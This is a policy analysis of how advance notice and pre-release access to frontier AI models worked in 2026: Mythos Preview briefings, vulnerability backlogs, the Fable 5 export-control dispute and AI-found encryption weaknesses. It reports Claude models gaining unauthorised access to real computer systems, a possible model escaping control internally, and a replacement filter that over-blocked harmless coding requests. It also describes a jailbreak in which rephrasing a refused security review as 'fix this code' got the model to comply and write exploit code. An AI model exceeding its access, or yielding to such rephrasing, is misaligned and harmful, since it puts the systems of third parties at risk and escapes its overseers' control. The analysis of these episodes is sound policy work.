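The table also covers four agencies with similar jobs. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps American banks, power plants and other essential services defend against cyberattacks. The National Security Agency (NSA) is an American intelligence service that also protects government networks. BSI is Germany's federal cybersecurity office, and ENISA is the European Union's cybersecurity agency.

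| Date in 2026 | Who | What they got | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 29 March, probably by mid-March | Senior US officials | Briefings | Anthropic's statement; unnamed sources for the timing |
| About 31 March | Heads of seven technology companies | A call from Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent | Unnamed sources |
| Before 7 April | CISA and the Commerce Department | Briefings | An unnamed Anthropic official |
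| Before launch, exact date unknown | UK AISI | Access for testing | UK AISI, which calls the tests "pre-deployment" |
| 7 April | About 50 companies and other organisations | Access, which many already had | Anthropic's announcement |
| 7 April | Heads of large American banks | A warning from Bessent and the chair of the Federal Reserve | Unnamed sources |
| By 11 April | BSI | Talks with the developers, no access | BSI's president |
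| By 14 April | CAISI | Access for testing | A Politico report |
| By 19 April | NSA | Access | Unnamed sources |
| 7–8 May | Chief information officers of US agencies | Briefings | Unnamed sources |
| 1 June | ENISA | A promise of access, with terms still open | Unnamed sources; ENISA confirmed the talks |
| About 9 June | CISA | Full access | Unnamed sources |

Most of the American rows rely on anonymous sources, many of whom had reason to favor one side. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and President Trump had ordered agencies to stop using its products. Officials who liked the model gained from reports that everyone wanted it. Others disliked the company and could use interviews to criticize it, as one did in Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access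 to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* by accusing it of using "fear tactics" to win friends in government.

CNBC, citing two sources, reported that the call with company heads included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chiefs of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, xAI and two security firms, and that they discussed what to do if AI began to favour attackers. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* later attributed the call to Mythos, which seems right given the dates. At least one participant already knew far more about the model by then than the officials asking the questions.

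The meeting with the banks is better supported, because two news organisations found sources for it. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) described a meeting at the Treasury on launch day with the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs. Bessent and Jerome Powell, chair of the Federal Reserve, wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risk and were taking precautions. Reuters heard the same account from two people (Azhar, Méndez and Thomas, *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks, sources say*). Asked about the meeting on television three days later, the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back until officials had "figured everything out".

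### What notice bought in the first weeks

Warnings to banks are the easiest response to compare because several countries gave them. The Americans met their banks on launch day. The Bank of Canada met the big Canadian lenders three days later, on 10 April, and the Bank of England was planning something similar. By 16 April the German banking association was consulting the finance ministry and other authorities, according to Reuters' *German banks examine risks of Anthropic's Mythos with authorities* (2026). Advance notice seems to have given the United States a lead of three to nine days, but some of that was luck, since most of the bank chiefs were already in Washington for another event.

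Organisations that could use the model had a much larger advantage. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them serious. Bloomberg's sources also said that several of the banks at the Treasury meeting had access and that the government had asked them to look for weaknesses. At least one of the banks Bessent had been warning about the model, JPMorgan, was already using it as a launch partner. The Treasury did not have access and was still negotiating for it later that month.

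Less is known about what government bodies did with the model. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA had it by 19 April, but the two sources did not explain how the agency was using it. Most other organisations were searching their own networks. Politico reported that CAISI was testing how well the model could hack, but Reuters could not confirm this in *Federal agencies skirt Trump's Anthropic ban to test its advanced AI model* (2026).

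UK AISI was more useful to other countries because it published its results. It warned that the simulated networks were easy targets and recommended installing updates, restricting access and keeping good logs. That advice would have been sound a year earlier, but the published results meant that other governments no longer had to take Anthropic's word for what the model could do.

Agencies without access mostly repeated what others had told them. Three weeks after the launch, California's emergency services office put out a bulletin, Cal OES's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), which drew on public descriptions by Anthropic and Palo Alto Networks, a Glasswing partner. BSI's president, Claudia Plattner, had not been able to test the model, but she had learned something of how it worked by talking to the developers, as *Germany's cyber agency alarmed by AI tool from the US* (2026) reported.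 She expected "upheavals" in how people deal with software flaws. Of the eight European cyber authorities Politico asked, only BSI had been in contact with Anthropic, according to heise online's *Anthropic*.

EU institutions spent the spring asking for access to Mythos. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 May, Lucilla Sioli, who runs the Commission's AI Office, confirmed that her staff had talked to Anthropic but had not been given access. The company had just declined a meeting with members of the Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesman said that the AI Office would be able to insist on access once its enforcement powers began in August. The following week, OpenAI offered the Commission access to its own cyber model (LaCasse, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). Joachim Nagel, the head of Germany's central bank,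 had told a conference in April that all relevant institutions should have access to Mythos, so that a few big American companies did not gain an unfair advantage (Bloomberg, *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says*, 2026).

Some speakers at the hearing did not think the wait was a disaster. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, said companies were successfully repairing their own software with weaker models already on the market. Despina Spanou of the Commission wanted to talk less about Mythos and more about basics, including an EU cybersecurity law that some member states had not yet written into national law. Both had an interest in sounding calm, since they were speaking for institutions that had been left out. But Epoch AI found that older models were already good at finding flaws, which supports their view.

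The lead-time inequality shows why access mattered more than notice. The delay between launch and serious effects was unusually long here, because Anthropic had kept the model back and attackers would have to wait for something comparable. A security executive quoted by Nolan understood people at Anthropic to expect a comparable model in six to 18 months. If it took six months, an agency that got both the news and the model at launch had 26 weeks to find and fix vulnerabilities. Four weeks' notice before launch would have made it 30. An agency that had to wait nine weeks for the model, as CISA did, had only 17 weeks left to use it. This calculation slightly undervalues older models as tools for defence, and it ignores attackers who were already using them. Anthropic had caught a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude against about 30 organisations in 2025.

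### Finding flaws faster than people could fix them

Anthropic reported in its *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May that, in about six weeks, it and roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical, the two most serious grades. The company gave the most detail about more than 1,000 open-source projects it had searched itself.

| Serious flaws in open-source software, by 22 May | Number |
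|---|---|
| Flaws the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Of these, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Of those checked, real | 1,587 |
| Of those checked, real and high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers, including some unchecked | 530 |
| Fixed | 75 |

About 14% of the reported flaws had been repaired. Anthropic gave three reasons for the low figure. Most reports were recent, and maintainers customarily get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. Some repairs are not announced, so the count was probably too low. Open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, were also overwhelmed, having already received a flood of worthless AI-written bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average.

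The backlog remained over the following months. In early June, Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) counted 1,596 flaws reported to maintainers and 97 fixed. Five months into the programme, the security firm VulnCheck counted 202 fixes in Anthropic's ledger, less than 1% of the models' findings. Fewer than a tenth of the findings had reached a maintainer. The 90-day window explains much of the May figure, but the earliest reports were well past it by the time of VulnCheck's count.

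In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the programme a fantastic publicity move, denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and found it odd that almost nothing had been patched. The complaint that Anthropic refuses to release details is fair, because outsiders can't judge how serious an undisclosed flaw is. But one would also expect a low repair rate if a machine can find flaws in minutes and a tired volunteer has to fix them, and the people who checked 1,752 of the flaws found that nine in ten were real.

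Companies repaired their own code much faster. In three weeks, customers of another Anthropic product patched over 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy. They needed staff who were allowed to change the software, but not a special model. Anthropic had nonetheless put most of its funding into model access, offering up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview and giving $4 million in cash to open-source security groups.

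If a government had been told in March that a small number of maintainers would soon receive a very large number of reports, it could have approved money to pay more people to handle them. It would not have needed the model or a list of flaws. Hiring takes months, so not everyone would have been in place by 7 April. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) described checking, reporting and patching as the bottleneck and said that the company was still discussing with others how to do much more of this work.

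### CISA had notice and little else

CISA's case suggests that telling agencies sooner would not be enough. Anthropic had briefed the agency, but in late April it still did not have Mythos Preview, according to two people who spoke to Axios. The simplest explanation is that CISA lacked the capacity to use it. The agency had lost more than a third of its workforce, and Trump had proposed cutting its budget by as much as $707 million. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, told lawmakers that its resources were "more limited than I would like".

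The cuts might have slowed CISA's use of the model, but they don't explain as well why the agency didn't have it. Axios could not establish whether the turmoil had contributed to the delay. Other civilian departments were waiting too. The Treasury wanted the model to help protect the financial system, and a senior official said the Energy Department was worried about Chinese attacks on the electricity grid. The Miami Herald reported that Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, had written to departments that safeguards had to be in place before the government could release even "a modified version".

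The decision had moved to the White House, where Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was among those negotiating for the civilian agencies. On 17 April Bessent and Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, met Amodei, and both sides called the meeting productive. But at the end of the month officials opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access from about 50 organisations to 120. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* reports that one reason was that Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve the added organisations without slowing the model down for the government.

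CISA finally received full access to Mythos Preview around 9 June, days before the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Cairncross's office had still not decided how the agency should use the model, according to an official cited in Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*. Anthropic had briefed agencies' chief information officers a month earlier, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month*, but some federal technology leaders still complained that the White House had told them too little about how to use the model.

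CISA first had to wait for permission, and a staff shortage would probably have delayed it next. More notice could have brought the permission sooner. If the White House had started negotiating in mid-March, when it probably first heard about the model, and taken as long as it later did, CISA would have had the model in mid-May. That assumes officials would have felt the same urgency before the headlines, which is doubtful while the Pentagon was fighting the company in court.

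Advance notice also helps an agency that is short of staff. With two-thirds of its people, an agency needs 15 weeks for a job that used to take ten, so it gains more from an early start, provided it can finish at all. But CISA's main task is to warn others. It could not share a confidential briefing with a water company, and without the model it had no findings of its own to pass on. By the time CISA got access, many of the organisations it serves were getting the model directly. On 2 June Anthropic had announced about 150 new partners in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers.

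### Why telling more people carries a risk

There were good reasons not to give the model to everyone who asked, including Anthropic's own record. The company had lost control of its announcement in March, and on launch day, according to The Next Web, a small group in a private online forum got into Mythos Preview without permission. Governments have also lost control of hacking tools, with worse results. In 2016 a group called the Shadow Brokers published tools that experts widely believe came from the NSA, and criminals and states later used some of that code in WannaCry and NotPetya, two of the most damaging cyberattacks on record.

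The chance of a leak rises with each organisation given access, even if each one is unlikely to let an outsider in. If each has an independent 1% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one leak among 50 organisations is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. It is 70% with 120 organisations, the number the White House objected to, and 87% with the 200 or so that Anthropic had approved by June. The 1% is an invented figure, and Anthropic made the new partners meet security requirements first, which should lower the risk.

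How much a leak matters depends on what gets out. The March leak revealed that the model existed and what it was good at, and it probably did more good than harm, because it gave everyone outside Washington 12 days' warning. A stolen login is worse, but Anthropic can cancel it. Losing the list of unrepaired flaws would be the most dangerous, because a thief could use it without any AI. In May that list included 827 confirmed serious flaws in open-source software that Anthropic had not yet reported to anyone who could fix them. For many of its findings, the company had published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that lets it prove later what it knew without revealing it now.

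Most of the agencies left out in April needed much less than that list. With one paragraph on what the model could do and when Anthropic would announce it, BSI's counterparts could have prepared advice and finance ministries could have called their banks. Sending that paragraph to 27 governments would have carried very little risk, because Fortune had already published most of the information.

Access is harder to share safely, and it worries both those giving it and those receiving it. ENISA was due to become the first EU body with the model, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026), but in early June it was still negotiating with Anthropic. heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reported that one open question was how much of European systems the American company could see when European agencies used its model to search them.

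## What still came as a surprise after pre-release testing began, June to November 2026

By June 2026, leading developers were telling the American government about new models before launch and letting it test them, access it had lacked before ChatGPT. Yet three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department forced the company to withdraw the model over a weakness that senior officials had apparently heard about only the night before.

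### The order Trump dropped and then signed

The alarm over Mythos Preview in April led the White House to draft an executive order on testing new models. President Trump was due to sign it on 21 May in front of company leaders, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the leaders were already flying to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, Trump's former AI "czar", had phoned the president that morning. Sacks reportedly warned that a voluntary review could turn into a licensing system and give China the lead.

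Trump signed the order 12 days later, without a ceremony. The government's review window had shrunk from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026), but Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the text nearly identical to a draft leaked in May. The argument inside the administration continued. In September, Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026) reported that senior officials had been meeting almost daily for months to plan possible guardrails.

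The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), concerns hacking. The NSA's director uses a classified test to decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered" and so qualify for the voluntary early review. Officials had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the arrangement. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the order a step in the right direction. On the day of the signing, O'Brien reported in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026) that Londoño also worried so much discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was fighting with, such as Anthropic.

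Anthropic launched Fable 5 a week later. A full 30-day review would have had to start by 10 May, before the order existed, but officials had been testing the model anyway.

### What notice of Fable 5 covered

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but only Fable 5 had the full safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, the US government, UK AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours in the weeks before launch trying to break Fable's safeguards. None found a "universal jailbreak", a trick that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities.

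A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government several times about the launch date and nobody objected, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The administration doesn't seem to dispute that it knew. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, several sources said officials had made clear that this launch would be the first test of the new order.

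On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a jailbreak. Its researchers had taken open-source code with known weaknesses, added some deliberate flaws and asked Fable 5 to review it for security problems. Fable refused. According to CEPA, a think tank, they then asked it to "fix this code", and it complied. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. At least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning.

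| Question | What the US government had before 9 June |
|---|---|
| When would Fable 5 launch? | The date, according to a source close to Anthropic |
| How well could such a model hack? | Access to Mythos Preview since April |
| Did the safeguards hold? | Weeks of testing, with no universal jailbreak |
| Would "fix this code" get round them? | Apparently nothing |
| How serious must a jailbreak be before officials step in? | No agreed standard |

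It's unclear whether Amazon ran its tests on its own initiative. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. If it did, officials could have tried to arrange the same tests before launch, when a bad result would have meant a delay instead of a recall.

### Two accounts of 12 June

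Officials spent much of Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to an Anthropic source, they gave the company 90 minutes to take down both versions. The Commerce Department's order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, and users lost access by about 10 p.m. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

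The administration had a serious security argument. Anthropic considered the underlying model too dangerous to sell to the public without safeguards. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* pointed out that Fable might be dangerous too if people could easily get round those safeguards. Sacks wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had found the jailbreak, and that Dario Amodei refused to fix it or withdraw the model. "Export controls were a last resort after begging them for hours," a senior official told Politico, as quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

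Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* first reported that officials also suspected a group linked to China had gained access. Semafor could not establish how the officials knew, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the concern. Still, an official with a credible report about a model already open to the public couldn't be sure on Friday afternoon how widely the trick would work.

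Anthropic replied that the trick was narrow and that officials had given it no written details. A source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to fix anything. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which Anthropic published on 30 June, reported that less capable models could find the same flaws. Every model the company tested could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models.

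Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who thought the researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders ask. She concluded that the controls harmed American cybersecurity. More than 100 security experts and technology executives asked the government to lift the controls, according to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*.

Anthropic has the stronger argument on the technical question. Most of the models it used for comparison were already on sale, so outsiders could check its claim, and the signatories of the open letter made much the same point. Amodei's behavior on the phone is harder to judge because the accounts come from people with a stake in the dispute. Even a minor flaw was worth fixing, and people might have expected a company that advertises its caution to offer a pause.

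Anthropic and the government settled fairly quickly. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return to certain trusted partners (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that stopped Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, although it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) noted that the market had returned to where it was before the government stepped in.

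The lead-time test suggests that an earlier discovery could have allowed a fix before release. The order and the repair took 18 days in total, so testers would have had to find the hole in the first 12 days of a 30-day review. They might have missed it, and some holes will always appear after launch, because users spend far more time with a model than testers do. Anthropic described Fable as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If 1% of them used it for an hour each, they would spend more than a million hours with it, compared with thousands for the testers.

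Officials and Anthropic could have agreed in advance on how to respond to jailbreaks. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each one on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily others could learn it. Amazon's trick would score low on the first measure, if Anthropic's tests are right, and probably high on the last, since anyone might ask a chatbot to fix some code. A shared scale wouldn't have ended the argument on 12 June, but it would have given both sides something more specific to discuss than whether the company was taking the matter seriously.

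### GPT-5.6 and the pressure to volunteer

Officials acted before the launch of OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6. On 24 June, Sam Altman told staff that the government wanted the model to go first to a short list of partners and would approve access "customer by customer". Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, traced the request to talks with the National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office, and called it the first of its kind. OpenAI began the limited preview two days later and planned a wider release in the following weeks.

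This used advance notice much better than the Fable order had. Nobody lost a tool they already relied on, and officials gained time to see how a small group used the model. But the government had just shut down the best product of OpenAI's rival, so OpenAI's agreement was voluntary only in a narrow sense. One person described the new situation to Axios as a "de-facto licensing regime", and an administration official said any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the government. Sacks had reportedly warned Trump about something close to this in May, though he defended the action against Fable in June.

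Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, feared that the Fable order would discourage developers from being open with the government. That would do serious harm, because a voluntary system depends on what companies choose to reveal. So far Anthropic has promised to reveal more, offering officials earlier access to models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and prompt notice of significant jailbreaks.

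### A framework that few people can read

*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House finished its testing framework by the 1 August deadline but would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The framework covers the hacking abilities of advanced American models, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The government can therefore learn early how well a new model breaks into computers, if the developer cooperates. The June order has no provision for telling an education or labour department about a model that matters to it.

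Outsiders now see fewer of the test results. The order spreads responsibility among the NSA, CISA and other bodies instead of giving CAISI the central role. Days after the order, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations.

There are good reasons to keep the test secret. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a hostile government could learn which abilities worry the NSA most. It's harder to see why the procedure has to be secret too, because companies could know how long a review takes, who decides and how to object without seeing the test questions.

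Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and right wanted the government to publish the framework. Large companies had read it, but officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that in August lawmakers criticised the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc". Without the framework's text, Congress can't easily tell whether the reviews work or treat companies equally.

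Protect Democracy, the nonprofit that sued for the framework, received 132 pages in September. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the pages revealed the framework only "very partly". The Information reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which had also helped to slow GPT-5.6, refused to release the key documents in November.

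### Allies at the back of the queue

The Fable order surprised foreign governments as much as it surprised Anthropic. Al Carns, a British member of Parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using the model when it became unavailable. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, called the episode a "wake-up call" about depending on other countries' technology.

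The order also interrupted ENISA's talks with Anthropic about the terms of access to Mythos. The agency began testing Mythos 5 about three months after Anthropic's offer in late May, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not receive. An insider said UK AISI had not received it either.

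Britain had more access to lose, because UK AISI had tested Mythos Preview and Fable 5 before launch. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until an American review was complete. The aim was to make sure American systems were secure before sharing the models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Neither the White House nor the companies immediately commented.

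The American reason makes sense, since each extra organisation with access increases the risk of a leak. But unless the developer also postpones its launch, the American review leaves Britain less time for testing. UK AISI had only three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, so a one-week delay would have left it with none. Other countries relied on UK AISI's published results in April. Without them, and with CAISI no longer publishing, those countries may have only the developer's own claims about what a new model can do.

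### Models that nobody has released

In July 2026, a hack at Hugging Face, whose website developers use to share AI models, involved OpenAI systems. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) lists it among several serious incidents caused by unreleased models. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and CBS News later covered another.

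The June order is poorly suited to events like these because its review period counts back from a release. Suppose a developer starts using a model internally on 1 March and plans to give it to partners on 1 July. The government's 30-day review would then begin on 1 June. If the model breaks into another company's network in mid-April, the harm comes about six weeks before officials get access. In the lead-time inequality, L is one month and S is about minus two and a half months, so even the fastest agency could not act in time.

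Developers can approach the government sooner, because the order lets them ask whether a model still under development counts as covered. A careful developer might ask before its staff start using the model. But the order doesn't require companies to ask, or to report an incident. Anthropic's new promises cover pre-release access, jailbreaks and misuse, but wouldn't clearly cover a model that escapes control during the company's own work. California's quarterly summaries of internal risks go to the state rather than the federal government.

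The gap matters more as internal models pull further ahead of public ones. In November, more than two dozen sources told Axios about debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI over unreleased models. The sources said both companies had models far more powerful than any they had released and were struggling to make them safe enough for the public. Worried employees are probably more willing than contented ones to talk to a reporter. But there is also public evidence that the models are powerful. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

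OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed a recent model's training to improve security.

Some people at the companies want to stop releasing the most advanced models and use them only internally. That might well protect the public from misuse, but the 30-day review would then never begin, and officials could know least about the most capable models. A duty to report when internal use starts, or soon after an incident, would not depend on a launch date. The regular internal reports that Charnock and colleagues proposed would cover even models never meant for release.

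## Encryption weaknesses reported to the US government before the public, summer to December 2026

On 2 December 2026, the US government announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the encryption now in use. The June order's 30-day review was timed from a model's launch, but the companies had found the weaknesses with unreleased models. They told the government anyway, apparently months before the public learned of the findings. This gave officials time to prepare detailed advice, but replacing encryption takes years. The advice was also so guarded that experts disagreed about what had gone wrong.

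### How public-key encryption works

Two computers can scramble their messages with a shared secret key, but first they have to agree on that key over a network where others may be listening. Public-key cryptography solves this problem by giving each side a public key, which anyone may see, and a private key, which stays secret. Calculating the public key from the private key is easy, but the reverse is, as far as anyone knows, extremely slow.

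RSA, which dates from 1978, relies on multiplication being easier to do than to reverse. Multiplying 53 by 61 to get 3,233 is quicker than working back from 3,233 to 53 and 61. In RSA-2048, a common version, an attacker would have to split a 617-digit number. Elliptic-curve cryptography starts from a known point on a curve and "adds" the point to itself a secret number of times. A computer can safely publish the resulting point because nobody is supposed to have a fast way to recover the secret number. Cryptographers have rated a 256-bit key on a good curve about as strong as a 3,072-bit RSA key.

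Both systems handle key exchange and digital signatures. Key exchange gives two computers a shared secret, which keeps their messages confidential. Digital signatures prove that a website is genuine or that a software update comes from its maker.

Nobody has proved that either calculation is hard to reverse. People trust RSA largely because mathematicians have worked on factoring for about 350 years without finding a fast method, as Steve Bellovin of Columbia University explains in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026). A large enough quantum computer could break both systems, though nobody has built one. NIST therefore ran a long public process to choose replacements and published the first of these "post-quantum" standards in 2024. The main ones, ML-KEM for key exchange and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Because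 the mathematics is different, they should also help if somebody finds a way to break the older systems with an ordinary computer.

### What the public could see before December

On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a US post-quantum signature standard. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, but one researcher working with Claude Mythos Preview effectively halved its key strength in 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. Each bit of key strength doubles an attacker's work, so a drop from 128 bits to 64, for example, makes a key about 18 billion billion times easier to break. No deployed system used HAWK, and its designers withdrew it the next day.

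In October, Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted two assumptions that computer scientists had used for years about how hard certain problems are. An internal Anthropic model had produced the proof. The resulting speedup was tiny and did not affect encryption, but encryption also depends on unproved assumptions about how hard certain problems are. By the end of November, AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

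Google DeepMind's findings were more relevant to systems in use. According to a report on Digg, the company announced in early November that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA within weeks. One concerned older signature protections, and the other factoring many keys at once. Most websites have moved from these older keys to longer ones.

On 30 November, Anthropic published work on lattices, the mathematics behind the new standards. Bellovin joked that an attacker would need a quantum computer bigger than the universe. Anthropic had shared the results with the government and a group of outside cryptographers before publishing them.

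An official who followed these announcements had a good general warning by early November that AI was getting better at attacking cryptography, but none of the announcements revealed that the labs had found weaknesses in algorithms that protect the internet today.

### From private reports to a public warning

Some of the sequence comes from official statements, and some comes only from the press.

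| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 22 June | President Trump orders a faster federal move to post-quantum encryption | Executive order |
| Summer | AI companies begin private talks with the NSA and CAISI | Axios report |
| Unknown | Officials ask the companies to pause the work | Axios report |
| Unknown | OpenAI and Anthropic find weaknesses and "promptly" report them | The companies' statement |
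| Unknown, by 3 December | Britain learns of the discovery from the United States | A named British official |
| 2 December | NSA advisory, joint agency statement and endorsement by technology companies | Official and company statements |
| 3 December | A newspaper links the warning to OpenAI and Anthropic | Financial Times report, since confirmed |
| 5 December | OpenAI and Anthropic confirm their discoveries | The companies' statement |

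Constantin (2026) summarised the Axios report of 6 December in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*, but could not verify it. According to this account, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that their models were advancing far faster than expected on the relevant mathematics. The companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. It is unclear whether all of them paused when officials asked. The same report describes NSA reviews of unreleased models as more thorough than the public knew.

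In a joint statement, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director wrote that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but did not name the companies or the algorithms.

Anthropic (2026) published its joint statement with OpenAI three days later. Researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately, "in recent months", while testing unreleased models. The companies said the flaws were in the underlying mathematics, had always existed and did not affect the post-quantum standards. They had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when.

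The companies' statement supports the outline of the Axios report, but not its dates or the reported request for a pause. The summer talks may have started as a general warning that models were getting good at this kind of mathematics, and become advance notice of a particular weakness only when somebody found one.

### What the notice bought

The NSA published an advisory that organisations could start following the same day. gHale (2026), in *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, lists its six steps:

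1. Find out where the organisation uses cryptography.
2. Move secure connections to TLS 1.3, a modern version of the system that protects web traffic.
3. Set up post-quantum certificate authorities, which vouch for other people's keys.
4. Replace or reconfigure certificates and the keys that sign software.
5. Update software and firmware, the built-in software that runs a device.
6. Decide what to do about equipment that nobody can upgrade, and watch for weak cryptography that remains.

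Most of the list was familiar. Keenan Skelly, chief executive of Divergent Labs, pointed out that the NSA had already told operators of national security systems to use these algorithms, and said, "What's new is the clock." The agency could have published nearly the same list without hearing from any AI company.

*What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026), by the maintainer of the Go programming language's cryptography library, reports that the NSA changed one piece of advice. The agency now accepts a "hybrid" key exchange, which combines an elliptic curve with ML-KEM so that an attacker has to break both. It had previously recommended against hybrids, but this one is the most widely available post-quantum option. An agency can reverse such a recommendation within a few months, and many operators can then quickly follow the new advice.

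Eight large companies endorsed the government's call on the same day: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). Their support matters because they run much of the software and cloud computing that other organisations use. When they upgrade a browser or a phone, millions of people get better encryption without doing anything.

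OpenAI and Anthropic also moved up their own switch to post-quantum encryption, from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and began strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping people attack widely used cryptography.

The timing was also useful for government purchasing. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reported that new equipment for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, which was 30 days away. *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) argues that a public advisory helps the person writing the next hardware contract, who can point to it when colleagues question the requirement. Suppliers also get the same message at the same time.

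If the Axios report is right, the companies' disclosures led the NSA to warn the public sooner than the companies expected. In most cases so far, officials reacted more slowly than the people warning them wanted.

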